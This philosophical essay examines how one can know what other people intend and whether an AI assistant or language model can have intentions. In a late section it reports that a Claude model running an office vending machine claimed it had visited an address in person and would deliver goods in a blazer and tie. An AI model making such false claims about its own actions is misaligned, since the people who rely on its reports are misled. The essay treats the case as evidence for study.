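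Both versions suit pain better than intention. Nearly everyone who touches a hot stove winces, but most people who see a postbox walk past it, and so does the woman on most days. Seeing the box leads someone to cross the road only if they have a letter they want to send, and she can't observe what the man wants any more than what he intends. Russell's premise that only one state causes the act is also false here. The man may be crossing to meet a friend, carrying an envelope that he is taking home. So far, his likeness to her supports the conclusion that he intends *something* by crossing, but she needs more evidence to say what.

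### One case against many

The usual objection is that nobody should draw a conclusion about billions of people from a single case. In *Analogies and Other Minds*, Benham quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who compares this to finding a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make a noise.

The English philosopher A. J. Ayer replied that each of us has thousands of cases as evidence, because we have observed our own mental states and behaviour together so often. Alec Hyslop explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005) why he and Frank Jackson rejected this reply in 1972. Not everything the woman does comes from an intention, so her thousands of cases show only that many instances of human behaviour come from intentions. That would be true even if some people who behave just as she does had no intentions. She needs to conclude that each person's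 behaviour often comes from intentions, but she has observed this in only one person, herself.

The French mathematician Laplace worked out how much a small sample can show someone who has no other knowledge. Suppose every possible share of people with intentions, from none to all, seems equally likely to the woman beforehand. If she then finds intentions in *s* of *n* people, the probability that the next person has them is

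(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With one positive case out of one, that is 2/3. If all *n* people so far have had intentions, the probability that the next *m* people all have them too is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

The probability that the next hundred people all have intentions is 2/102, or about 2%, and for the other eight billion it is about one in four billion. The figures are compatible because her own case makes it more likely that the share of people with intentions is large than small, but a share of, say, 80% is still quite possible, and a hundred people in a row with intentions would then be almost impossible. So she has some reason to think that the man on the corner has intentions, but hardly any to think that everyone does.

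Even 2/3 may be too high, because the rule treats her as someone picked at random. If only a creature with intentions could examine its own intentions, she was bound to find some, whatever the share among other people. She then learns nothing about that share from her own case, and the figures drop to 1/2 for the next person and 1/101 for the next hundred.

The result changes if she knows that intentions are like livers, in that either all normal human beings have them or none do. Finding an intention in herself then shows that all of them do. If she is unsure whether intentions are like this, let *w* be the probability she gives to "all or none", with "all" and "none" equally likely, and suppose that otherwise every share is equally likely, as before. She was equally likely to find an intention in herself whether or not "all or none" is true, so finding one leaves *w* unchanged but rules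 out "none". The probability that the next hundred people all have intentions is then *w* + (1 − *w*) × 2/102.

| Probability that all people have intentions or none do (*w*) | The next person has them | The next hundred all have them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 2% |
| 10% | 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 83% | 51% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is almost the same as the first, except at the very top. Her prior beliefs about how alike people are determine nearly all of the result, and her own case only rules out "none".

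Benham makes a similar point without the arithmetic. A sample's size doesn't determine how typical it is, and the less a kind varies, the fewer examples we need. A chemist can test one lump of gold and draw conclusions about gold. Hyslop and Jackson add that one case is enough if it can establish a causal link. Hyslop later argued that this has to be the link from a person's brain to her mental states, not the link from her mental states to her behaviour, because similar effects can have different causes, as when measles and flu both produce a fever. On this view, Russell's version is wrong to infer causes from effects. The woman should instead reason that her brain causes her intentions and that, since like causes have like effects, other people's similar brains cause intentions too.

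Anatomists have examined many brains, so her belief that people are built alike doesn't rest on a single case. But no two brains are exactly alike, and she can't tell from her own case which features of her brain matter. Dupré could say that she is still assuming she is typical in the respect that matters.

Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, offers a reason for the assumption. He argues that an observation supports a hypothesis only against background assumptions, so without any, the woman's case is no evidence about anyone else's. She can sensibly infer from her own belly button that other people have one, but not from her purple bow tie that they own one too. For minds, Sober thinks common ancestry can supply the missing assumption. If two individuals inherited the same behaviour from a shared ancestor, and two different inner mechanisms could produce it, a single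 evolutionary change can explain why both have the same mechanism, but at least two are needed if their mechanisms differ. Biologists generally prefer the hypothesis that needs fewer changes. This reasoning doesn't apply if the behaviour evolved twice, so we shouldn't credit slave-making ants with the motives of human slave-owners.

The woman and the man could have inherited from common ancestors the ability Bratman describes, to settle on doing something and then work out how, but nobody inherits a specific intention, such as to post a letter. So their shared descent gives her a good reason to think that he is able to intend things, but she can't learn from it whether he intends to post a letter or meet a friend.

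### Learning the word from one's own case

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, said in a 1958 paper that the argument's fundamental error was its starting assumption that people learn from their own case what thoughts and feelings are. Matthews (1998) recalls that Malcolm found the same error in H. H. Price's version, which compares other people's words with one's own, whereas the classical version compares bodies. In Price's example, someone hears "Look! There is the bus", turns round and sees it. Because he learned something new from the sounds, he infers that a mind produced them.

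Wittgenstein had illustrated the error with a story in which everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only by looking at his own. The boxes might all contain different things, or things that keep changing, or nothing, and people would still use the word in the same way. So if "beetle" has a use among them, it isn't as the name of what is in the box.

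If the woman had learned "intend" by noticing something in herself and naming it, it would be unclear what she could mean by saying that the man intends to post a letter. She might say that he has the same thing she has. Wittgenstein compared this to explaining "It is 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that the sun then has the same time as any place on earth where the clocks show five. We tell the time of day by where the sun is in the sky, so the explanation doesn't give the sentence a meaning.

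P. F. Strawson concluded in 1959 that nobody can ascribe mental states to herself unless she is prepared to ascribe them to others. In his view we start with the idea of a person, a single thing that can both weigh ten stone and intend to post a letter, rather than with the idea of a mind that some bodies might have. Someone who understands "I intend" therefore already understands "he intends", and some philosophers think this rules out a general doubt about whether other people have intentions.

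The beetle argument is weaker against intentions than against pains. The beetle is irrelevant because nothing anyone does depends on what is in the box. But we would hardly call a state an intention to post a letter if it didn't settle whether to post it, prompt the person to look for a stamp or lead them to walk past a postbox. The woman can therefore say what it would mean for the man to have the same kind of state. It is harder to say this about whatever makes a pain hurt.

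Malcolm's objection also confuses how someone learns a word with what evidence she has for applying it. A man may learn "appendix" from a textbook and then discover from a scan that he has one. The woman presumably learned "intend" from adults who applied it to her and to one another, which fits Gopnik's evidence that children learn to report their own and other people's beliefs together. She can still use her own case as evidence about others. But the objection does show that she probably didn't come to believe in other people's intentions by analogy, because she had to recognise some of them to learn the word. The argument can therefore at most justify a belief she already has.

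Strawson's conclusion is weaker than it looks, since being prepared to apply a word to others doesn't make it true of them. People were once prepared to call their neighbours witches, and they were wrong. Doubt about whether anyone else has intentions can remain even if the woman had to learn to talk about other people before she could express it.

### Intentions in court

Criminal courts have to decide what other people intended. English judges and textbook writers often say that nobody can look into the mind of the accused, so a jury must infer his intention from what he did and said and from the circumstances. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, argues that lawyers who think of intentions as hidden in this way are committed to the argument from analogy. He repeats the one-case objection to that argument and adds that the jury could never test its conclusion. A doctor who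 infers measles from a rash could in principle look for the virus, but examining the defendant's brain wouldn't provide a similar test. Scientists would first have to find out which brain states are intentions, which would require knowing when other people intend things.

Some lawyers suggest that a defendant's own statement proves his intention directly. Duff replies that they can't say this if they think we observe only bodies, because the jury would then hear only sounds and would have to infer that someone was trying to tell them something.

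Duff thinks we start from intentional actions, and that the mistake is to suppose we start from bare movements. Nobody could infer much about a man's intentions from a description of how his limbs moved through space. We infer that Ian intends to go to London because he has bought a train ticket, and buying a ticket is already an intentional action. Likewise, when Ian punches Pat in a pub, a witness sees him punch Pat, rather than seeing a hand touch a chin and then inferring an intention behind it.

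The witness could be wrong, since Ian may have been demonstrating a boxer's left hook and misjudged the distance. Duff says she would correct this mistake by learning more about the situation, without having to discover anything hidden in Ian's mind. In a well-known case, Mrs Hyam poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and set light to it. To find out why, we have to ask about her relations with Mrs Booth and with a Mr Jones, the precautions she took against discovery, her failure to call the fire brigade, and what she would have done if Mrs Booth had already moved away. Duff compares this to working out the meaning of a book with some pages missing.

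This is a convincing description of how people ordinarily find out what others intend, but what observers don't know can matter a lot. In 1984 two striking miners, Hancock and Shankland, pushed concrete off a bridge into the path of a taxi taking another miner to work, and killed the driver. Duff thinks that anyone who knows that a man waited on a bridge with a block and pushed it as a car approached can readily see what he was aiming at. The miners said they had meant only to block the road or frighten the man. The appeal courts replaced their murder convictions with manslaughter because the trial judge had given the jury misleading guidance on how to infer intention. People could still argue about whether the miners had intended serious harm, even though everyone agreed about what they had done.

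Several other philosophers hold that we can perceive what is in people's minds. According to Dretske, we can see *that* a person is angry without seeing his anger, just as we can see that a poker is hot without seeing its heat. A wife can see that her husband is angry if, in the circumstances, he wouldn't look that way to her unless he were. On this account the woman can see that the man is going to post his letter without using her own case as a premise. Hyslop suspects that she needs the premise after all when somebody asks why the man's look and movements are evidence of anything. Dretske could answer that she only has to be reliable, even if she can't show that she is. He accepted that this gives her no answer to a sceptic. In his view we can know *what* other people think and feel, but we only presume that they think and feel at all, which matches what he said about knowing one's own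 mind.

Perception also doesn't reveal an intention that nobody has acted on. At five o'clock the woman's colleagues can see her working on an invoice, but nothing they see suggests that she intends to go to a postbox. Duff calls such intentions "bare" and compares them to promises, since both are ways of committing oneself to a future action. Other people mostly depend on being told about bare intentions.

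### Being told, and imagining oneself in his place

The colleague who asked the woman whether she was going straight home learned what she intended from her answer, not by comparing her with himself. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought that statements like hers have a unique place in our knowledge of other people, and that sooner or later we have to ask why we should believe them. According to *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), a set of course notes, Austin answered that we are entitled to trust what people tell us unless there is some concrete reason not to, and that this trust neither has nor needs further justification. More recently, Anil Gomes has suggested that testimony may be a basic source of knowledge about other minds.

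If this is right, the colleague can know about her intention without relying on a premise about his own. But he has to take her to be telling him something. If a parrot said "I'm going to post a letter", he would learn nothing about its plans. Testimony is therefore a good way to find out *which* intentions a person has, once we accept that she has some, but a poor answer to someone who doubts that she has any. It also passes on the speaker's mistakes. An experimenter who believed the split-brain patient Joe would have concluded that Joe left the van because he wanted a Coke.

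Another way to work out what someone intends is to imagine being in his position. The woman pictures herself on the corner with an envelope in her hand, looking at the postbox, and finds that she would cross and post it. Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed different versions of this idea, which is called *simulation*. They opposed the view that people understand each other as Sellars's Jones did, by applying a theory. Heal argued that a person can use her own mind to think through what follows from another's thoughts, without a theory of how one thought leads to another.

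This method depends more on likeness than any of the others. If the man's mind works differently from hers, she will misjudge him, however vividly she imagines his situation. Gordon tried to avoid any inference from oneself to others. In his version, she imagines being the man instead of asking what she would do and then ascribing it to him. But she still makes the imagined decision with her own mind. She may not need her own case as a premise to reach an answer, but to defend it she needs some reason to think that he is like her, and the one-case objection then returns. Heal asks what further thoughts someone will have, given the thoughts we already know he has, which assumes that he has some.

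### Explaining and predicting what people do

The most common answer among philosophers is probably an inference to the best explanation, though Hyslop says that no answer can plausibly claim majority support. On this view, the woman should believe in the man's intentions because they explain what she observes better than anything else does, just as physicists believe in electrons because electrons best explain what they observe. Robert Pargetter, who defended the view in 1984, considered three rival explanations and found them all implausible: that God moves other people about like puppets, that the woman is the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and that other people have mental states entirely unlike hers.

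Pargetter thought that this avoids the one-case objection because it doesn't use one's own case. Andrew Melnyk replied in 1994 that behaviour alone isn't enough, because we couldn't learn that pain *hurts* from the way people wince and cry out if we had never felt any. That seems right about pain, but intentions are different. Someone could hypothesize that the man is in a state that has settled what he will do and is now guiding how he does it, even if she had never noticed such a state in herself. Jones introduced thoughts in this way, before anyone had reported having one.

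Intentions are also easier to check than pains. Critics of the argument from analogy complained that nobody could ever verify its conclusion. Ayer pointed out that even telepathy wouldn't help, because any pain the woman felt would be her own. Hyslop and Jackson answered that if the conclusion can't be verified, it can't be refuted either, so the argument is no worse off overall. But the woman can usually find out whether the man intends to post his letter by watching him for another minute. If he does, he will put it in the box unless something stops him. If he finds the box sealed, he will probably look for another one or take the letter home. If he was crossing to meet a friend, he will do none of this.

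Duff thinks that this connection with action is part of what intention is. He argues that it makes no sense to suppose that people might never do what they intend, because a state with so little connection to behaviour wouldn't count as intending. He concludes that an intention can't be a separate inner state whose link with behaviour each of us discovers in our own case. His argument doesn't support that conclusion. Nothing would count as a poison if it never harmed anyone, but a chemist can find arsenic in a cup before anybody drinks from it. Similarly, a particular intention could be a separate state that causes a particular action, even if there could be no intentions in a world where nobody ever acted on them. Duff's point does mean that the woman needn't learn from her own case alone that intentions lead to action, since anyone who understands the word "intention" knows that they generally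 do.

So the woman can form a hypothesis about the man's intention without using her own case, and she can test it by watching him. But Pargetter's three rivals don't include Churchland's view that nobody has intentions and that neuroscience will one day explain the man's behaviour better. Watching the man post his letter can't rule this out, because Churchland also expects people with stamped envelopes to cross the road to postboxes. But if the woman knows that she crossed the road because of an intention, Churchland is wrong that nobody has intentions, and it would be strange if a man with a similar brain and the same ancestors had crossed for an entirely different kind of reason. If she doesn't know this about herself, his intention is as doubtful as hers.

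## From people to machines

Before she left her desk, the woman asked an AI assistant that could use her email to send her sister a copy of the letter once the sister's flight had landed. It replied, "I'll send it at six." If her colleague had typed those words, she would have thought he intended to send it. Step 6 of the argument depends on whether she has a similar reason to think the assistant intends to.

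People resemble one another in at least four ways that could support an inference from one's own intentions to someone else's. They behave alike, their brains are built alike, they inherited those brains from common ancestors, and something in the other person seems to do the job that an intention does in oneself. Because people share all four likenesses, someone making the inference about another person never has to ask which of them supports it. A machine can have one without the others, so the question has to be asked when the inference is about a machine.

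The assistant shares some of her behaviour, mainly her use of words, but it is built differently. It runs on silicon chips, and its neural network resembles a brain only loosely. It also has no ancestors in common with her, so Sober's reason for expecting two relatives to have the same inner mechanism doesn't apply. Function is harder to judge. Bratman describes what intentions do without referring to neurons or ancestors, so a machine could in principle have a state that plays the same part in planning. But the woman can't tell from one sentence on a screen whether the assistant has such a state.

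How far the argument from analogy extends therefore depends on the version. Mill required a body like his own and Hyslop a brain like his own, and the assistant has neither. Price compared words, so his version could extend to almost anything. He said that if the rustling of an oak's leaves formed intelligible words that told him something new, he would have evidence that an intelligence like his own animated the tree. Malcolm objected that even if a tree answered questions, this wouldn't show that it understood them, because we expect a child who understands a word to pick out the things it applies to. That takes looking, pointing and fetching, and so something like a human body. Douglas Long, who discusses the example and the objection in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, replies that we wouldn't doubt that a prisoner locked in a pillory understands words if he can describe accurately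 where things are, even though he can't fetch them. By that standard, the assistant's lack of arms is only weak evidence that it doesn't understand words.

### Whether one would have to be the machine

Geoffrey Jefferson, a British brain surgeon, said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. The mathematician Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said that, in its most extreme form, this view implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. But then the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man, and each of us should doubt that anyone else thinks. Turing said that people usually avoid this dispute by the polite convention that everyone thinks. He expected that Jefferson would rather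 accept an oral examination as a test. An examiner might ask the writer of a sonnet about a summer's day why "a spring day" wouldn't do as well, and the writer might answer that it wouldn't scan.

Turing's reply defeats the demand for certainty, but it doesn't show that the case for intentions is as strong for the machine as for the man. The woman will never be the man, but he has a brain like hers and the same ancestors. These are reasons to credit him with intentions, and she has no such reasons in the case of the assistant. Even being the machine might not settle the matter, since the split-brain patient Joe was wrong about why he left the van, although he was in the best possible position to know.

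Jefferson also asked, more reasonably, that the sonnet come from thoughts and not from what he called the chance fall of symbols. Whether it does depends on what caused the words, and people can investigate causes without being the thing they investigate.

Searle raised a different difficulty in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He describes a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by shape in the rulebook and passes back other characters, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He follows a program but understands none of the questions, so Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding.

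Some critics gave an answer like Turing's. They said that Searle knows only from behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so he ought to credit a computer that behaves equally well with understanding it too. Searle replied that the question is what he ascribes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. What he ascribes can't just be running a program and producing the right output, if both can occur without understanding.

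This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an intention is nothing more than a program with the right output, but the woman's question is about evidence. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever (2025) compare her sort of case to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. Jones might be innocent, but that mere possibility doesn't make it less reasonable to suspect him. They argue that the Chinese room likewise shows only that fluent answers *could* mislead us, which we already knew.

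Searle needs a feature that people have and computers lack, and he proposed the brain's power to cause mental states. He thought a computer could not acquire this power just by running a program. He credited apes and dogs with mental states partly because they are made of similar stuff to us, and he allowed that something made of other materials might have the same power. But he didn't say what the power consists in, so nobody can check whether a machine has it.

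### Baker on the first person

Lynne Rudder Baker, who defended beliefs and intentions against the eliminativists, denied that computers could have them. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues as follows:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

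She treats the first premise as a definition. For the second she relies on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to have and endorse a thought such as "I shall do A". The first-person perspective is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, rather than under a name or description. Oedipus lacked the relevant first-person thought when he ordered a search for the killer of Laius, because he didn't know he was the killer.

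Baker uses a story about a millionaire, J. Johnson, to show that such thoughts are irreducible. Kidnappers hit him on the head, and he loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm, where he earns barely enough to live on. He reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire, so he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy but not that J. Johnson is. He can hold either belief without the other, so they aren't the same belief.

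Intentions work the same way. Suppose the woman reads on a rota that the person at desk 12 will post the letters tonight, and she approves. If she has forgotten that desk 12 is hers, she doesn't yet intend to post anything.

Baker gives several reasons for the third premise. A computer that prints "I" refers to itself, but so does the label on a bottle of poison that reads "Don't drink me". She also imagines a computer, Q, that answers correctly about itself and another computer, R, when it has to use their names, but answers as if it were R when it has to use "I". Someone thinking in the first person can't make that mistake. Smith, for example, may mistake a heart attack for heartburn, but she can't be wrong about whose chest hurts.

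Baker also thinks no one could program a first-person perspective. A program applies rules to items of information, and no rule leads from third-person information to first-person belief. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was the killer. She thinks better hardware wouldn't help, because third-person language will always be enough to describe what a computer does. Similarly, when a self-defrosting refrigerator defrosts itself, it is only defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

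The example of Q is less damaging than it looks. Q's program misuses a word, as some small children do when they say "you" for "I". Baker's point about Smith concerns thoughts, and she still needs to show that a computer lacks first-person thoughts. The argument about rules would also count against children. If nobody can *infer* a first-person perspective from third-person facts, children must acquire theirs without inference, and a machine might do the same by being built or trained in a certain way. Baker herself says that our inability to list observable conditions sufficient for having the perspective doesn't show that we could never be justified in ascribing it to a machine.

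Berkich (2018) attacks the second premise instead in *Machine Intentions*, written partly as a homage to Baker. He prefers an account of Davidson's on which someone does one thing with the intention of doing another if she favours the second, believes she will do it by doing the first, and these attitudes cause her action in the right way. Suppose that Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith gets where he meant to go, but only by accident.

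This account does not use the word "I". Baker could answer that Smith must at least believe that *he himself* will get to London. Berkich replies that Smith need only have a belief that is in fact about himself, which requires some way of representing himself but not self-consciousness. He gives the example of Thog, a caveman who would lose precious seconds escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree".

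Thog poses little problem for Castañeda, who requires only a disposition to have the thought. The account that Berkich borrows concerns the intention *with which* someone acts, but no action accompanied the woman's intention at five o'clock, and none accompanies whatever lies behind "I'll send it at six". A plan for later has to settle who will carry it out, so Baker's point about the rota applies.

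Berkich can draw more support from Baker's later work, which distinguishes a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog that wants the bone it buried digs in the right place. It reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself, and Baker counts it as a minimal agent. Berkich suggests extending this to machines. He says that Baker, in her earlier argument, pictured a program as something like the notched disks that steered a child's wind-up car. Modern machines, he says, can gather information through sensors, learn from it, and even write programs. Mission controllers told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and selected routes around obstacles.

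Baker's complaint was about the kind of information a machine has, not where it came from, so showing that a machine can learn things its programmer never knew doesn't answer her directly. The rovers are more useful as an example of the rudimentary perspective. A map that places a rock two metres *ahead* locates it in relation to the rover, much as the dog's bone is over *there*. Berkich grants that this would be the crudest kind of intention, and that someone would still have to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires. Baker's argument may therefore rule out intentions that require a concept of oneself, but it doesn't rule out every kind.

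### Whether a complete mechanism leaves room for intentions

Many people have a simpler reason for denying that the assistant intends anything, which is that engineers know how it works. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, gave the most careful version of this argument, applied to people. He imagines a theory of the nervous system that can explain and predict every movement of a person's body, except those caused by outside forces. *Mechanism* is his name for the view that such a theory is true.

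Malcolm gives the example of a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat after the wind blows it onto a roof. He argues that if mechanism is true, and the state of the man's nerves was sufficient for every movement he made, then the man would have moved in exactly the same way without intending to get his hat, so his intention doesn't explain his movements. Since a state that never affected behaviour wouldn't be an intention, mechanism implies that nobody has intentions.

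Malcolm didn't conclude that nobody acts intentionally. He pointed out that asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserted mechanism would be a counterexample to it. A person could hold it consistently only about everybody else. Mechanism might still be true, and he called this a harsh and perhaps insoluble conflict in human thought. The woman, then, couldn't use the argument on the assistant alone. If a complete mechanical explanation rules out intentions, a complete neuroscientific explanation of the man would rule out his as well.

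One objection is that the man's intention *is* a state of his nerves, so without it his nerves would have been in a different state and he wouldn't have climbed. Malcolm thought it meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain, and hopeless to explain how having an intention and being in a certain neural state could be one property. Long replies that nobody has to explain this. It is enough that, on this occasion, certain events in this man's brain would not have happened if he hadn't wanted his hat. A physiologist can then explain the man's leg movements without mentioning the hat, the man's wife can explain what he is doing up there, and the two explanations don't compete.

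Some explanations do compete. Malcolm imagines a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. The man didn't open it, and Malcolm thinks a complete account of the nerves would likewise show that he didn't move his hand. Long points out that the cases differ. We can tell that the man didn't open the door because his hand had no connection with the latch, but finding nerves that move his hand doesn't reveal a similar lack of connection.

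Physiology can sometimes show that a movement wasn't an action. Someone who touches a hot stove will say that she jerked her hand away, but the hand starts to move before any signal reaches her brain, so it would be more accurate to say that the hand jerked. Long imagines an experimenter who has blocked the nerves to a man's finger and fitted his arm with radio receivers. The man agrees to raise his finger when a red light comes on. When it does, the experimenter raises the finger by remote control, and the man believes he raised it himself. To rule this out, we would want to trace the movement back through his own muscles and nerves to the parts of his brain that deal with the light and the instruction. A complete mechanism would then be evidence *for* his having acted.

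Long's argument seems stronger. Malcolm's claim that the man would have climbed anyway assumes that we could remove the intention without changing the nerves, which his opponents deny. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he hadn't proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible, and hoped his paper would provoke a convincing defence of the opposite view.

The same reply works against the common remark that a language model, the kind of program behind the assistant, just predicts the next word. Cappelen and Dever compare this to inferring from "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" that he is *just* a basketball player. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes the point with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system does, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Descriptions at these levels complement one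 another, and a psychological description could be another.

Shevlin adds the qualification that only some everyday concepts are sensitive to the mechanism. People with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, can still judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. We say that they do this without images, rather than with an unusual sort of image, because having an image means doing the task in a particular way. Shevlin thinks that the concepts of belief and desire are less sensitive to the mechanism. If Bratman is right about what intentions do, the concept of intention is probably less sensitive too, and knowledge of the mechanism could count against the assistant's having intentions only by showing that nothing in it does what intentions do.

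### Words learned from people

The source of the assistant's words is a more serious matter. Engineers first train a language model to predict missing words in a huge amount of human writing, then adjust it to hold a conversation and behave as they want. People often write "I intend to" and "I'll send it at six", so a model that has learned to continue their text would produce such sentences whether or not it had intentions.

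Shevlin distinguishes this from the complaint about mechanism. Two accounts of why a system produced a certain sentence can compete, even though two descriptions of the system at one time needn't. If the training already explains the sentence, an intention is at best unnecessary. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised the same problem about feelings. They called it the gaming problem, because a system trained on human text can meet our behavioural tests for feelings without having any. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober made a similar argument about consciousness and mimicry. A harmless butterfly may have the wing pattern of a poisonous one because birds avoid the pattern, and a bird that knew this would no longer treat the pattern as good evidence of poison.

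Bayes's theorem shows how little evidence remains. Suppose the woman begins by giving the assistant a 10% chance of having intentions. She thinks the words "I'll send it at six" 95% likely if it has them and 94% likely if it doesn't. After reading the words, her probability should be

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.94) = 0.095 / 0.941,

or about 10.1%. If the words had been only 10% likely without intentions, they would have raised it to 51%.

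A hundred such sentences would raise a probability of 10% to about 24% if each were a separate piece of evidence. They raise it by less than that because the same training explains them all, so someone who has seen one should expect the next. The training makes the sentences nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make them evidence of the opposite, so it gives her no reason to go below 10%.

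Children also learn "I'm going to" from other people, which may seem to raise the same problem for the man on the corner. Shevlin answers that people acquire their concepts through long physical interaction with the world and with one another, which is unlike learning from text. This is true, but a further argument is needed to show that the difference matters. A simpler answer is that the woman doesn't depend on what the man says, because what she knew about his brain and ancestry already made it very likely, before he spoke, that he has intentions. She has no comparable prior reason to think that the assistant does.

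The words are evidence of a mind somewhere, as Price said about parrots. A parrot that tells us something new usually learned the sentence from a person. Long suggests that if Price's oak really talked, we might find wires in the undergrowth leading to a person at a control panel. We would have reason to attribute a mind to the tree itself only if we found in it something like sense organs, a memory, and a centre that used both to control the leaves. A language model falls between these cases. Nobody sits at a control panel composing its replies, but it learned to compose them from sentences written by millions of people.

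The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues suggest treating a language model's remarks as lines spoken in a role. We can follow what Hamlet intends without thinking that he exists. But when we watch Hamlet, an actor with intentions of his own speaks the words. Shevlin asks what takes the actor's place in a language model. He compares early models to a Surrealist parlour game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result makes sense although no one planned it. He finds the comparison less convincing for current assistants, which keep a steady character and respond to new images, web pages and people.

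Actions might be better evidence than words, but they also need careful interpretation. A timer could send the email at six just as the assistant does. But if the assistant learns that the flight is late, works out the new arrival time and waits, it has done something that a timer can't do and that people do because of their intentions. This too might be imitation, since the training texts are full of people who adjust their plans, but imitation can't be the whole explanation in a case that no text describes. To continue such stories correctly in unfamiliar circumstances, a model may need a state that maintains the goal and guides the choice of means. Parent's account of how people learn to talk about themselves faced the same problem, since a trigger for "I intend" that gave the right results looked very like an intention. The training would then explain how the model acquired the state,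 rather than show that it lacked one.

A machine might also have no such state. Shevlin reports that when Anthropic, an AI company, had a version of its Claude model run a vending machine in its offices, the model produced messages saying that it had visited an address in person and would deliver goods in a blazer and tie. Nothing in the program could have guided such a delivery. To find out whether more ordinary statements of intention reflect such a state, we need evidence from inside the models. Philosophers such as Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein have begun to study what they represent internally.

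### For and against ascribing intentions to language models

Cappelen and Dever think we can decide whether a machine has intentions without examining its internal workings. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it answers correctly. Cappelen and Dever argue that answering a question is a speech act, that speech acts are actions, and that anything that acts has intentions that set the goal of its actions. They claim only that each step is good evidence for the next, not that answering *consists* in having intentions. Someone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions but rejects the later steps has to explain why we so readily infer what a student knows from the student's answers.

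Baker accepted nearly the same links between speech acts and intentions, but she argued that since computers can't have intentions, they can't make assertions, ask questions or make promises. Cappelen and Dever reason in the other direction, from ChatGPT's answers to its intentions. The links alone don't show which argument is right, so the case for ChatGPT's intentions depends on the observation that it really answers.

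In defence of the observation, Cappelen and Dever say that people are extraordinarily good at telling what has a mind. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine, and they estimate that we are right well over 99% of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed a few simple rules, is a possible counterexample. But they point out that a company vice-president who unknowingly typed to it called the conversation ridiculous after four of its sentences, whereas many people have talked to current models at great length.

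This record comes almost entirely from a world in which only people could hold a conversation, and it may not carry over to one in which machines can too. Someone who has picked mushrooms safely in one wood for forty years may still poison himself in a country where a deadly species looks like his favourite. Cappelen and Dever reply in a footnote that how we detect minds doesn't seem to depend on outward form, since we readily attribute minds to strange fictional creatures. But those creatures resemble us in speaking fluently, which is what developers train models to do. The comparison with Jones has the same problem. If he lived in a town where a film company employed hundreds of people to stand over dummies with knives, his innocence would be more than a bare possibility.

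Keshet (2026) takes the opposite side in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, concluding that language models are not morally responsible for what they produce. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action and regard the action as its own, which in turn requires states that mean something to the agent itself. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend is responsible in this way, but someone who knocks a friend over during an epileptic seizure is not.

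Keshet, an engineer, argues from how language models work. At each step a model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The program then either takes the most likely one or picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes from a shortlist, so the same request can produce different replies. He argues that this variation is not choice, because nothing has weighed the alternatives or endorsed one of them. In his view, models that write out intermediate steps before answering only repeat this process. He also argues that a model's words are about things only because people interpret them, so they have at most derived intentionality, like a thermometer's reading of 22°C.

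He is right that a random pick isn't a decision, but its presence doesn't rule one out. In Schurger's model of spontaneous movement, random fluctuations determine exactly when a person flexes her hand, but she had still agreed to flex it. If a language model has anything like an intention, we should expect to find it in whatever makes "I'll send it at six" so much more probable than "I'll send it at nine", not in the final random pick. Whether a process at that earlier stage could weigh alternatives depends on what the calculation does, and calling it a calculation doesn't settle the question, as Long's reply to Malcolm showed.

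Keshet's argument depends more on the claim about derived intentionality, which Keshet supports with Searle's Chinese room and the work of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire a meaning of their own. Dennett would reply that human intentionality is derived too. Keshet answers functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, by arguing that the right inputs and outputs don't establish that a system's states mean anything to it. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the states mean nothing to the system.

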